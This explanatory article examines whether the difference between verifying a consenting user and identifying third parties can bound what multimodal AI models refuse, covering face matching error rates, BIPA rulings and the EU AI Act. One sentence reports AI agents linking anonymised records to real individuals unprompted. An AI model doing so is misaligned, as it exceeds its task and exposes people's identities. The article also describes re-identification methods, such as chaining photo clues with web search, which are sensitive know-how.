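# Verifying a consenting user and identifying other people as a boundary for what AI models refuse

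## Verification, identification and consent

Multimodal AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take images or sound as well as text. Users ask them about photos, many of which show people. A user might upload a snapshot of a face with a passport scan and write "confirm that this is me", or upload the snapshot alone and write "who is this?"

Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be, as when a user asks a model to "confirm that this is me". Identification means finding out who an unknown person is, traditionally by comparing them with many stored people, as when a user asks "Who is this?" One proposal for what models should refuse, here called the consent rule, builds on this difference. Under this rule, models may help verify a consenting user but should refuse to identify third parties, meaning people in the image who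 are neither the user nor someone who has agreed to be recognised. The rule is appealing because someone who asks for a check of their own face knows about it and usually wants something from it, such as access to an account, whereas a stranger in a photo is unaware of the request and may have good reasons to stay unnamed.

### How face matching works

Dedicated face recognition systems, such as those in phones and passport gates, first find the face in a picture and crop it out. An algorithm then turns the crop into a face template, a string of numbers that a computer can compare with the numbers from other faces. People cannot recognise a face from these numbers. *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the term "enrolment" for storing a template and attaching it to a person. The stored templates or photos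 make up the reference database.

The system computes numbers from a new picture in the same way and scores their similarity to a stored template. Two pictures of one person never give identical numbers, because light, angle and age change, so the score only estimates how likely it is that both show the same person. The operator therefore has to set a threshold, and scores that reach it count as a match.

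This can go wrong in two ways. In a false match, pictures of two different people score above the threshold. In a false non-match, two pictures of the same person score below it, and the phone's owner has to type a PIN. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), plots the false match rate at each threshold so that operators can aim for the rate their application needs. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* describes a revision of NIST's identity guidelines that tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

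Now take a stricter system, with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100,000. An impostor who tries to pass as one particular person succeeds, on average, once in 100,000 tries. Run the same algorithm at the same threshold as a search instead, with a photo of someone who is not in a reference database of one million people. The computer makes a million comparisons, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, so the operator should expect 10 false matches. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the formula for the chance of at least one, where N is the number of people in the database:

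1 − (1 − FMR)^N = 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.99995

If a single check has a 1 in 100,000 risk of a false match, a search of a million people at the same rate returns at least one wrong person about 99.995% of the time. The chance is lower for smaller databases, at about 63% with 100,000 people enrolled and about 1% with 1,000. To reduce the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, the operator would need a false match rate of around 1 in 100 billion, and would miss more true matches as a result.

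The formula assumes that every comparison carries the same risk, but false match rates vary with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people compared. A database full of people who resemble the person in the photo therefore gives more false matches than a mixed one of the same size. Most search algorithms make N separate comparisons and sort the scores, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not, and that some of these adjust their scores to keep the false positive rate flat as the database grows. The figure of 10 does not apply to algorithms that make this adjustment.

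NIST (2019) distinguishes identification, where the match threshold is above zero, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and the system returns a list of candidates to examine. That list always has a top candidate, even when the right person is not in the database.

A false match in verification harms the account holder, who at least chose to use the system. When an identification search returns a false match, it attaches the wrong name to a photo and puts the person with that name at risk, even if they have never heard of the system.

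### Type of comparison and consent

All of this concerns the type of comparison. The person's consent is a separate matter, though the consent rule links the two as if one always came with the other. Verification and identification can each happen with or without consent, which gives four combinations.

| | The person has agreed | The person has not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| **One-to-one** | An owner unlocks a phone by face | A user checks whether two photos show the same acquaintance |
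| **One-to-many** | A club recognises its enrolled members | A user asks for the name of a stranger |

Phone unlocking is the easy case. In one of the ICO's examples, an employer hands out work devices and lets staff choose freely between a face check and a password. The face template is stored on the device, each attempt compares one new image with that template, and a PIN remains as a fallback. Even then, European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil rights organisations, accepts phone unlocking as lawful in the EU only if the consent is informed and the data stay secure, according to Biometric Update's *Defining remote biometric identification technically and legally*.

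A one-to-one check of someone else's photo is more awkward. Imagine a user who suspects that an anonymous dating profile belongs to a colleague. The user uploads the profile picture together with the colleague's portrait from the company website and asks whether they match. In technical terms this is the same operation as unlocking a phone, but the colleague has agreed to nothing, and a "yes" puts a name to the profile. The request is also trivial to make. When Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, tested openly available models, they supplied two face images and the question "Are these two images of the same person?" That wording works on anybody's photos. (The models did clearly worse than dedicated face recognition, though a user with a suspicion may not care.)

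Repetition further weakens the technical boundary between verification and identification. If most search algorithms make many one-to-one comparisons and then sort the results, a user with twenty portraits from a staff page can run a small search by hand. The user can ask the model to compare an unknown face with each portrait in turn, and each request may look permitted.

A face recognition system can also search many people who have all consented. From April 2022, members of the Spanish football club Osasuna could register with a selfie, a scan of their ID and explicit consent, then enter the stadium by face instead of by ticket, as Datenschutz-Notizen's *GDPR and biometric data* recounts. Since the face replaced the ticket, the gate presumably had to search the enrolled members. Taking part was voluntary, and ordinary tickets still worked. Spain's data protection agency still fined the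 club €200,000, holding that consent alone did not justify the processing when QR codes and digital tickets could do the same job less intrusively. The agency also prohibited further use and called for the deletion of the data, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics in live event venues face pushback from privacy regulators*. The club announced an appeal.

An opinion on airports from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, partly supports reading the Osasuna case as a sign that one-to-many matching is the real problem, whatever people have agreed to. *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares four designs for passengers who have enrolled. In two of them, the template stays on the passenger's own device or in an airport database under a key that only the passenger holds, and the checkpoint makes a one-to-one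 comparison. The Board found both acceptable in principle, subject to safeguards. In the other two, the airport or the airline holds the templates and the keys and searches everyone enrolled, and the Board found that these could not comply with EU data protection law. But the two pairs differ in who controls the template as well as in the type of comparison, and much of the Board's reasoning concerns control, because passengers lose control of their data and a breach could expose the whole database. The Board also did not assess whether the passengers' consent was valid. The case for treating one-to-many matching as worse in itself therefore has to rely mainly on the increase in false matches as more people are searched, and on what a large database makes possible.

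A search needs consent from both the people in the database and the people whose faces are scanned. The club's members have agreed, but a camera over a shared entrance also captures fans who never enrolled, and the system has to process their faces to determine that they are not members. EDRi makes this point about public surveillance. Even when the police are looking for one person, they scan every passer-by, so EDRi prefers to call the practice many-to-many matching. A club can reduce the problem with a separate lane for enrolled members, but a person wearing a camera in the street can't separate people this way.

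The consent rule was made for cases such as naming a stranger, which involves both a third party and identification. Its wording doesn't settle cases that involve only one of these. The colleague on the dating site is a third party, but the user has asked for a comparison, not a name. The club's members have agreed to be recognised, so they are not third parties, but recognising them is still identification rather than verification of a user. Someone who cares most about consent would refuse to check the colleague and agree to recognise the club's members, while someone worried mainly about searches and databases would do the reverse.

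### How a multimodal model arrives at a name

A general-purpose model can name a person without going through detection, template and threshold at all. There are at least four routes.

A model can learn to connect a face with a name during training, when it sees enormous numbers of pictures alongside text. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures what models memorise across images and text, and finds that they learn direct links but struggle to chain several together. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models notice edits to famous photographs, shows that faces are among the things learned. It used named people only if Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, could identify their portraits with no scene around them. This is naming from the face, where the model gives the name because it recognises the person's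 features. It does the same job as a one-to-many search, but an operator has no reference database to inspect and no threshold to raise. The people in that test were all public figures, and a model is much less likely to have learned the face of someone with few captioned pictures online.

A model can also identify someone from a reference image that the user supplies. If the user labels one photo "my cousin Ana", the model can compare it with another and say whether Ana appears there. Within a single conversation, this may involve only the two images and no stored face template. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), however, describes a long-term memory method that stores registered faces as numbers from ArcFace, a dedicated face recogniser, and tests it with up to 2,180 faces. The user's labelled photos then become face templates, and answering "who is this?" involves searching a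 private reference database. There is a practical reason to use a dedicated face recogniser, since on photos of people at different ages the ArcFace version scored 0.869, compared with 0.542 for a control that used a multimodal model's own representation of the image.

Naming from context means giving a name because of captions, clothing, places, companions or a web search. Bao and colleagues took 132 famous photographs, replaced the public figure's face with a synthetic one, and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Kimi-K3 still named the original person in 62.1% of its answers, and the highest rate among the models was 72.7%. The names must have come from the models' memory of each photograph as a whole. The models had very likely seen these images many times, so nobody should expect the same result from a holiday snapshot. But a correct name is poor evidence that a model recognised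 a face, and a face recognition test that uses celebrities in well-known scenes partly measures memory of the photographs.

Ordinary photos contain contextual clues, such as a name badge, a school crest or a street sign. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which models inferred private attributes with 76.4% accuracy from pictures that showed no people. Knowing someone's town, employer and hobby quickly reduces the number of people they could be, even without a name.

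A model with search tools can follow up on the clues it finds in a photo. The same paper cites a test on photos of people at private homes, in which OpenAI's older model o3, with web search and image zoom, placed the location with a median error of 1.09 km. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied the last step, identifying a person from scattered clues, by giving AI agents data without names and letting them combine it with public evidence. In the sparsest version of a well-known test built on film ratings that Netflix had released, the agents recovered 79.2% of identities, against 56.0% for a classical matching method. On the team's own benchmark, agents sometimes linked records to individuals when nobody had asked them to. None of these tests used faces, and applying the percentages to photos would be a guess. The method carries over easily enough, since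 a model can pick out clues in a picture and then search for them.

Only some of these ways of identifying someone create a face template. A memory built on a face recogniser creates one. A search tool also does if it is a face search engine, but the engine's operator holds the template, not the company behind the model. Reading a badge doesn't create one. It is less clear whether recognising a face learned in training does, because the model computes numbers from the image but need not keep a separate record for each person.

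Biometric law tends to depend on how data is processed, not on whether the result is a name. According to the ICO, a photograph becomes biometric data only after specific technical processing that makes it possible to single a person out. In the ICO's example, an employer who recognises a colleague on a recording of a meeting holds personal information about that colleague, but the recording is not biometric data. It becomes biometric data if the employer uses software that enrols everyone's voice and labels the speakers, even though the colleague is named in both cases.

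It makes little difference to a stranger in a photo whether a model identifies them by their face or by the name on their conference lanyard. A company writing rules for a model has more freedom than a regulator applying a statute, so it can forbid naming the person at all, instead of forbidding only facial recognition. But a model under that rule could not read a news photo's caption to a blind user if the caption named the person. Such a rule therefore needs an exception for names already on the page, and it needs to specify how much searching and inference the exception allows.

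## The Illinois biometric privacy law

Most of the large court cases over face recognition in the United States rest on one state law, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to people being able to sue under the law themselves. BIPA also requires consent, but at an earlier point than the consent rule, which governs what a model may answer. Under BIPA, a company needs written permission before it collects a scan of someone's face, whether it wants to verify a customer or identify a stranger.

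### Definitions and duties

The *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) defines a biometric identifier as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify an individual. The definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, demographic data, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. A company can therefore store a picture of a stranger, or a written description of a tall red-haired man with an anchor tattoo on his forearm, without any duty under BIPA.

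The law is less clear about face templates computed from photographs. Its definition of biometric information excludes anything derived from an excluded item, so a company could argue that a template made from a photo is excluded too. But the definition of a biometric identifier has no such clause, and it covers scans of face geometry, which may include templates. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court let users sue over templates that Facebook had computed from uploaded photos.

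Before a company collects biometric data, Section 15(b) requires it to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what purpose and for how long, and then to receive a written release. An electronic signature is enough, and the definition is broad enough to cover a click made with the intent to sign. An employer may make the release a condition of the job, which is a rather weak form of consent. But the release has to come from the person whose data it is or from their legally authorised representative.

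Other parts of section 15 apply after collection. A company that possesses biometric data must publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It may disclose the data only with consent or in a few listed situations, such as under a warrant. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent.

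These duties apply to any "private entity", which includes individuals and companies but not government agencies such as the police. The Act also exempts financial institutions subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and their affiliates. Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for their actual losses if those are greater. A court can also award lawyers' fees and order the violator to stop.

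### Consent for verification

These duties apply to both verification and identification. The legislators seem to have had verification in mind. The 2008 bill, also published by the Illinois General Assembly, mentions "Pay By Touch", a way of paying by fingerprint at banks, grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. In the findings, the legislators explain that this worried them because people can't change a stolen fingerprint the way they can change a stolen social security number.

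The best-known cases also concern people who were proving their identity. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park took a boy's fingerprint so that he could enter with his season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court held that he could sue over the missing notice and release without showing that anyone had misused the print. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a fast-food chain required an employee to scan her fingerprint to open her pay stubs and use the company's computers. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, placed both cases in the statute's "heartland". It listed them with a suit over hand scans for clocking in and another over a cafeteria vending machine that took payment by fingerprint.

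The people in these cases knew about the scans, since they had to put a finger or hand on a reader, but the companies still needed written permission. Some of the machines may have searched all enrolled staff instead of checking one person, but BIPA treats the two alike. The consent rule, by contrast, treats verifying the user as needing no further thought. A user who uploads a selfie and types "confirm that this is me" has agreed in the everyday sense, but has not received written notice of how long the company will keep the data or signed a release. The selfie checks that AI companies run on their own users raise the same issue.

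The law's exemptions depend on who does the checking. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled on a suit by a customer whose financial planning institution had used a contractor for voice identification. The customer said the contractor had not obtained written consent, but the court held the contractor exempt, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026) reports. A month earlier, the same court revived a suit over an eyewear retailer's facial scans because the retailer had not shown that the law's health care exclusion covered them, according to AHLA's *Seventh Circuit Vacates Dismissal of Biometric Privacy Suit Against Eyewear Retailer* (2026).

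### Damages and the 2024 amendment

*Cothron* is best known for its effect on damages, because the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises every time a company collects or transmits the data, not only the first time. An employee who scans a finger at the start and end of 250 shifts a year makes 500 scans, worth $500,000 in damages at the lower rate and $2.5 million at the higher one. The court acknowledged the risk of "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) recounts.

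The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. Repeated collection of the same identifier from the same person by the same method now counts as one violation, and the person can recover at most once. The employee with 500 scans a year can get $1,000 or $5,000, no matter how long the scanning went on.

The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending lawsuits, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* describes a period of inconsistent trial court decisions. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit decided three of the cases together in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad* and held that the amendment applies to pending cases. Illinois law applies a change retroactively if it concerns remedies and only prospectively if it changes what people may do. The legislature had rewritten the section on damages and left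 the duties in section 15 alone, so the court treated the amendment as a change to remedies. The judges added that damages under BIPA are discretionary, so plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a particular sum. JD Supra's *BIPA Bellwether* calls this reasoning well supported but points out that the Illinois Supreme Court has final authority over state law and could disagree.

Even with one recovery per person, total damages can be large for a product with millions of users. In early 2026 an Illinois state court certified a class action on behalf of every Illinois resident who had used Apple's voice assistant Siri since September 2014. Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026) reports that Apple's records showed more than 13 million Apple IDs with an Illinois billing address and a device that could run Siri. Some people presumably have several IDs, and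 some never use Siri, but every million class members would still add $1 billion in potential damages at the lower rate. An AI company with a popular chatbot that accepts voice and photos would face similar sums.

### Zellmer v. Meta

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him to it. He sued Facebook under BIPA, and the case reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Of the BIPA rulings discussed here, this one involves the situation closest to that of a third party in a photo that someone else gives to an AI model.

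The feature at issue was Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for the friends in a user's pictures. The Ninth Circuit's *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) describes four steps. Facebook's software cropped out the faces in a photo, centred and scaled each crop, and turned it into a string of numbers that Facebook called a "face signature". It then compared the signature only with the stored face templates of people who had switched on face recognition and were connected to the uploader. Facebook deleted each signature immediately afterwards, whether or not it matched, so it existed for a tiny fraction of a second.

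This was a one-to-many search through a small reference database, and it processed the faces of people who had never enrolled, as a camera over a shared stadium entrance does. Facebook had never asked Zellmer for permission and had no obvious way to do so.

The trial court ruled in 2022 that section 15(b) did not protect non-users, because Facebook could not get consent from every stranger caught on camera. The judge reasoned that Zellmer's reading would force the company to abandon Tag Suggestions everywhere to avoid breaking the law in Illinois, and that the legislature could not have intended such a burden.

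The appeal judges rejected this. Section 15(b) forbids collecting "a person's or a customer's" biometric data without consent, and the word "person" would be pointless if only customers had protection. Illinois courts apply clear wording even when the consequences are harsh. Non-users therefore have the same right as users, and a company isn't excused because its product makes consent impractical, even if the product can't work without scanning strangers.

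Zellmer still lost, because the judges decided that his face signature was not a biometric identifier. He had argued that every scan of face geometry counts, since the Act lists such scans without requiring that they identify anyone. The judges answered that an "identifier" is, in ordinary English, something that identifies. They drew on a US Supreme Court case about a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on her rival's door knob. The chemicals fitted the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court refused to stretch the term that far from its ordinary meaning. By the same reasoning, BIPA covers a face scan only if it could identify someone, whether or not the company ever uses it that way.

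Meta relied on a declaration from a product manager, who said that the numbers in a signature did not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them, that nobody could reconstruct a face from them, and that non-users remained anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict age and gender, that Facebook flagged his face as "recognizable", and that the data included the coordinates of his face within the photo. The judges found that none of this could single out a person. Gender rules out only about half of all people, and the system had wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman. The "recognizable" flag meant only that the picture contained a usable face. The judges upheld the judgment that Meta had won without a trial.

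The ruling on signatures is less secure than the ruling on non-users, which follows closely from the statute's text. Like a signature, a stored template doesn't let anyone work out what a face looks like, yet templates are routinely used to identify people. When a friend who was enrolled appeared in a photo, Facebook computed a signature in the same way and suggested the friend's name. Zellmer's signature was the same kind of data, but he stayed anonymous because Facebook had no template of him to compare it with. A court that considers what a signature could be used for might rule differently if a plaintiff brought expert evidence on this point. The Ninth Circuit limited its conclusion to the record before it and left open whether a company "collects" a signature that it deletes almost at once.

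The decision's reach is also uncertain because a court outside Illinois was interpreting an Illinois statute, and its ruling does not bind the Illinois courts, as Williams notes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains*. In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts followed the decision, and saw a possible split between appeals courts if they did not. He also found part of the opinion muddled, because the judges dismissed Zellmer's separate claim about the missing retention policy for lack of concrete harm when they had already decided that Facebook held no biometric data about him.

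### Photo albums on phones

Samsung and Apple phones sort pictures by the people in them, and customers have sued both companies. The suits raise the question of what "identify" means, and also of who controls a template stored on a customer's own phone.

A trial judge dismissed the Samsung suit in 2024, in part because the software could recognise faces but could not identify individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024). The Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on 7 August 2026 on a different ground. It assumed, without deciding, that the templates were biometric data, but held that a company possesses or collects such data only if it has some control over it. The customers had not alleged that their templates were saved anywhere except on their own devices, or that Samsung could access, modify or use them. The judges compared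 Samsung to a maker of the camera lucida, a prism that helps an artist trace a sitter's face, because the maker supplies the tool while the artist keeps the portraits.

An Illinois appeals court had reasoned similarly in *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), a case about unlocking a phone by fingerprint or face. It held that the phone's owner, not Apple, captures the data. A company therefore needs a BIPA release for verification when it takes the data, as White Castle did, but apparently not when the template stays on a device the customer controls. Europe's data protection authorities gave similar weight to who controls the data in their opinion on airports.

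In the Samsung ruling, the judges described users who photograph "friends, family, and other passersby" and create templates of them in the process. Under the court's reasoning, a passerby whose template is on somebody's phone has no claim against the manufacturer. The passerby might have a claim against the phone's owner, because the statute's definition of a private entity includes individuals, but the court did not discuss that.

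The case against Apple is still heading for trial. Apple's Photos app crops the faces out of each picture, computes a "faceprint" of 128 numbers for each face and groups pictures of the same person in a People album. Nobody disputes that Apple gave no BIPA notice and obtained no written consent. Apple argues that it has no biometric data and that the album never determines anyone's actual identity, according to MLex's *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (2025). Judge Nancy Rosenstengel let the case proceed as a class action in June 2026. Describing the plaintiffs' evidence, she wrote that the faceprints "uniquely identify face images" without attaching a name, as quoted by Cities 92.9.

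The disagreement is over whether telling one face from another counts as identifying a person, or whether somebody has to attach a name. In September 2026 Judge Rosenstengel left that question for trial, along with whether faceprints are scans of face geometry at all. Some of the data syncs to Apple's servers under end-to-end encryption, so Apple says it cannot read it. According to Rijo, the judge held that a company controls data it can lock, move or delete, even if it cannot read it. This need not conflict with the Samsung ruling, since the Samsung customers never made a plausible case that their templates had left their phones. She left for trial whether Apple also controls the faceprints that stay on the device.

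### A chatbot and a photo of a stranger

Suppose a user in Chicago uploads a photo of a woman on a train and asks a chatbot who she is. The model runs in the company's data centre, and the woman has signed nothing. None of the rulings above involved a chatbot, so the analysis below applies their reasoning and does not report settled law.

The upload alone is only a photograph. If the chatbot passes the woman's face to a dedicated face recogniser, the software computes a template, and the case starts to resemble *Patel*. (A face search company that the chatbot consults would have its own duties.) But a general-purpose model may only convert the whole picture, including the train seats, into numbers. The woman's lawyers would call the numbers representing her face a scan of face geometry. The company would reply that the numbers record no facial measurements and that it discards them after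 the model answers. Facebook said much the same about its signatures. The Ninth Circuit accepted that description but decided the case on whether the signatures could identify anyone, so this first point remains open.

Some AI companies may be in a weaker position than Facebook, which could say that it had no means of naming Zellmer. A company whose model learned thousands of faces in training can't say that about those people. The numbers computed from the face of the woman on the train can lead to her name if she is a well-known actor, but probably can't if she is a nurse with few photos online, in which case *Zellmer* favours the company. BIPA might then protect the actor better than the nurse, which is close to the opposite of what most people would want from a privacy law.

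A model that recognises an actor but has been trained not to name her may still have processed a biometric identifier, because the test in *Zellmer* is whether the data could identify her. This would be difficult to prove, because a plaintiff would have to show that the model could have named her, perhaps by testing a version without refusal training.

BIPA requires a company to get a release before it collects biometric data, regardless of how the model later answers. If a chatbot computes and stores a template of the woman's face without a release, the company may have broken the law even if the chatbot follows the consent rule and refuses to name her. If the chatbot instead reads her name off a conference lanyard, it could break the consent rule without violating BIPA.

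Control seems the easiest point for the plaintiff to prove here, because the company processes the photo on its own servers. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) advises that such companies will probably need a different defence from Samsung's. If the user instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a laptop, the developer looks like the maker of the camera lucida, and the user holds whatever the model computes.

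The company's legal risk would be greatest if its servers stored a template of the woman's face so that the chatbot could recognise her later. The user's permission does not protect the company. A box that reads "I have the consent of everyone in this photo" may shift some blame to the user, but it does not replace a release signed by the woman.

Two pending suits may clear up some of this. In October 2026 an Illinois user of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, filed a proposed class action over selfies he had uploaded. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports that he had asked for edited images, including a professional headshot, and alleges that Grok took and kept faceprints without written consent. The plaintiff is the user rather than a third party, and he did not want anyone identified. If the case gets far enough, the court will have to examine what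 a chatbot computes when it edits a face. If the plaintiff wins, it would mean that even a user's own request cannot replace the written release.

The other suit accuses Meta of harvesting Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI models. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the suit on two grounds. First, Meta argues that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their particular photos. Having to show this would be a serious obstacle for anyone who suspects that a model learned their face in training, since outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. Second, Meta argues that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA's exemption for financial institutions and their affiliates covers the whole company, not just its financial business. If the judge accepts Meta's second argument,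 BIPA would therefore stop applying to its photo features and smart glasses as well, and other technology companies with a payments arm would surely try the same defence.

### Texas

Texas has had a comparable law since 2009, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act. It protects almost the same list of identifiers and requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing one for a commercial purpose, but the consent need not be in writing. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. Even so, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in July 2024 in a case that also concerned Tag Suggestions, a month after it had defeated Zellmer. Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision* also cites a billion-dollar settlement between the state and Google in 2025. Since January 2026 the Texas law has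 exempted developing and offering AI systems, unless someone uses or deploys the system to uniquely identify a specific individual. An AI company therefore has more room in Texas than in Illinois to process faces for other purposes, such as editing a headshot. The exemption does not clearly separate verification from identification, because a system that confirms a user's identity arguably identifies a specific individual too.

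## The EU AI Act and data protection law

Two European Union laws apply when a company scans someone's face. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs nearly all handling of personal data and has stricter rules for biometric data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and it treats verification far more leniently than identification. The Act is an imperfect legal precedent for the consent rule, because its boundary depends largely on whether people take part in the comparison rather than on whether they agree to it.

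### Definitions

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines biometric verification as the automated "one-to-one verification, including authentication" of people's identity by comparing their biometric data with data provided earlier. Biometric identification is the automated recognition of human features to establish who someone is by comparing their biometric data with that of individuals "stored in a database". Remote biometric identification is a narrower category that covers AI systems for identifying people "without their active involvement, typically at a distance", by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

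The Act's recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law. Recital 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines identification "irrespective of whether the individual has given its consent or not". The definition excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, for instance to unlock a device or enter a building.

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does. As Kindt (2025) notes in *EU biometric data regulation*, the GDPR's definition covers only data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person, and the AI Act drops that condition. The legislators wanted to cover systems that read emotions or sort people into groups without identifying anyone. In the Illinois case *Zellmer*, Meta won by arguing that its numbers could not identify the man in the photo. That argument would not take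 a face scan outside the AI Act's definition.

### Bans, high-risk systems and the exclusion

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, two of which concern face recognition directly. One is using AI to build or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage. The usual example is Clearview AI, an American company that licensed face recognition to police forces. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Italian and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million under the GDPR, and that the Dutch authority fined it €30 million.

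The scraping ban does not cover targeted collection, such as gathering pictures of one suspect, or scraping tools that do not use AI. It applies to creating and expanding databases, so the Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap for police forces that search databases built before the ban. Under the Commission's guidelines on banned practices, posting photos on social media does not count as consent to inclusion in a face recognition database.

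The other ban prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for certain victims and missing persons, to respond to serious threats to life or of terrorism, or to find suspects of listed serious crimes. A member state that wants to allow these uses must pass a law requiring prior authorisation by a judge or an independent authority. Kindt points out that the ban does not cover private companies, or public bodies acting for purposes other than law enforcement. Their systems fall into the next tier, as do police searches of recorded footage.

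That next tier is "high-risk". Annex III of the Act, which Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces, lists remote biometric identification systems first. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documentation, and allow for human oversight. Some organisations will also have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting feedback on a template for that assessment until January 2027.

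The same entry in Annex III excludes biometric verification systems "the sole purpose of which" is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The legislators reason in *Recital 17* that verification is likely to have a "minor impact" on fundamental rights compared with remote identification, which may process the biometric data of many people who are not actively involved.

This reason compares typical systems by how many people they scan and whether those people are aware of it. It applies well to the contrast between a passport gate and a network of street cameras, but less well to a chatbot, because a user who asks for the name of one stranger isn't scanning a crowd. The stranger is still unaware of the request, though, and a popular chatbot could receive many such requests a day.

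Most of the Act has applied since August 2026, but of the rules described above, only the two bans apply so far. They took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that violate them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. The duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and it became applicable three days later. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to an October 2026 update of the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A company that launches a face identification service in the EU today must comply with the bans and the GDPR, but the high-risk rules won't apply for another year.

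### Active involvement and consent

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of these definitions. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and took feedback until 23 June. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* reports a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect, but no formal timeline for adoption. At the end of July, a Mayer Brown survey (2026) listed the transparency guidelines as final and the high-risk guidelines as a draft, and no final version of the latter seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would not be binding, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

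The draft sets three conditions for a system to count as remote biometric identification. Its purpose must be biometric identification, it must identify people without their active involvement, and it must compare their biometric data with a reference database. People are actively involved only if they take part, for example by consciously stepping in front of a sensor. Telling them about the system isn't enough. A metro gate that recognises passengers who walk up to it is therefore not remote, but surveillance cameras on the ceiling of the same station are.

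People can take part in something they never agreed to, and the Commission's examples include several such cases.

| System in the draft guidelines | Has the person agreed? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Police compare a mugshot taken in custody with a database | No | Not remote |
| A stadium gate checks everyone who enters against a blacklist | Not in the case of a banned fan | Not remote |
| Registered visitors walk through a corridor of cameras to a concert | Yes | Not remote |
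| A broadcaster searches its archive for public figures | Not specified | Remote, high-risk |
| Investigators run a reverse image search for a terrorist living undercover | No | Remote, high-risk |

The mugshot is the clearest case. A suspect under arrest can hardly refuse to be photographed, but the Commission counts sitting for the photograph as active involvement. The consent rule would forbid using the photograph to search a whole database, because the suspect is a third party who has not agreed. The AI Act, however, does not treat the search as high-risk under this heading.

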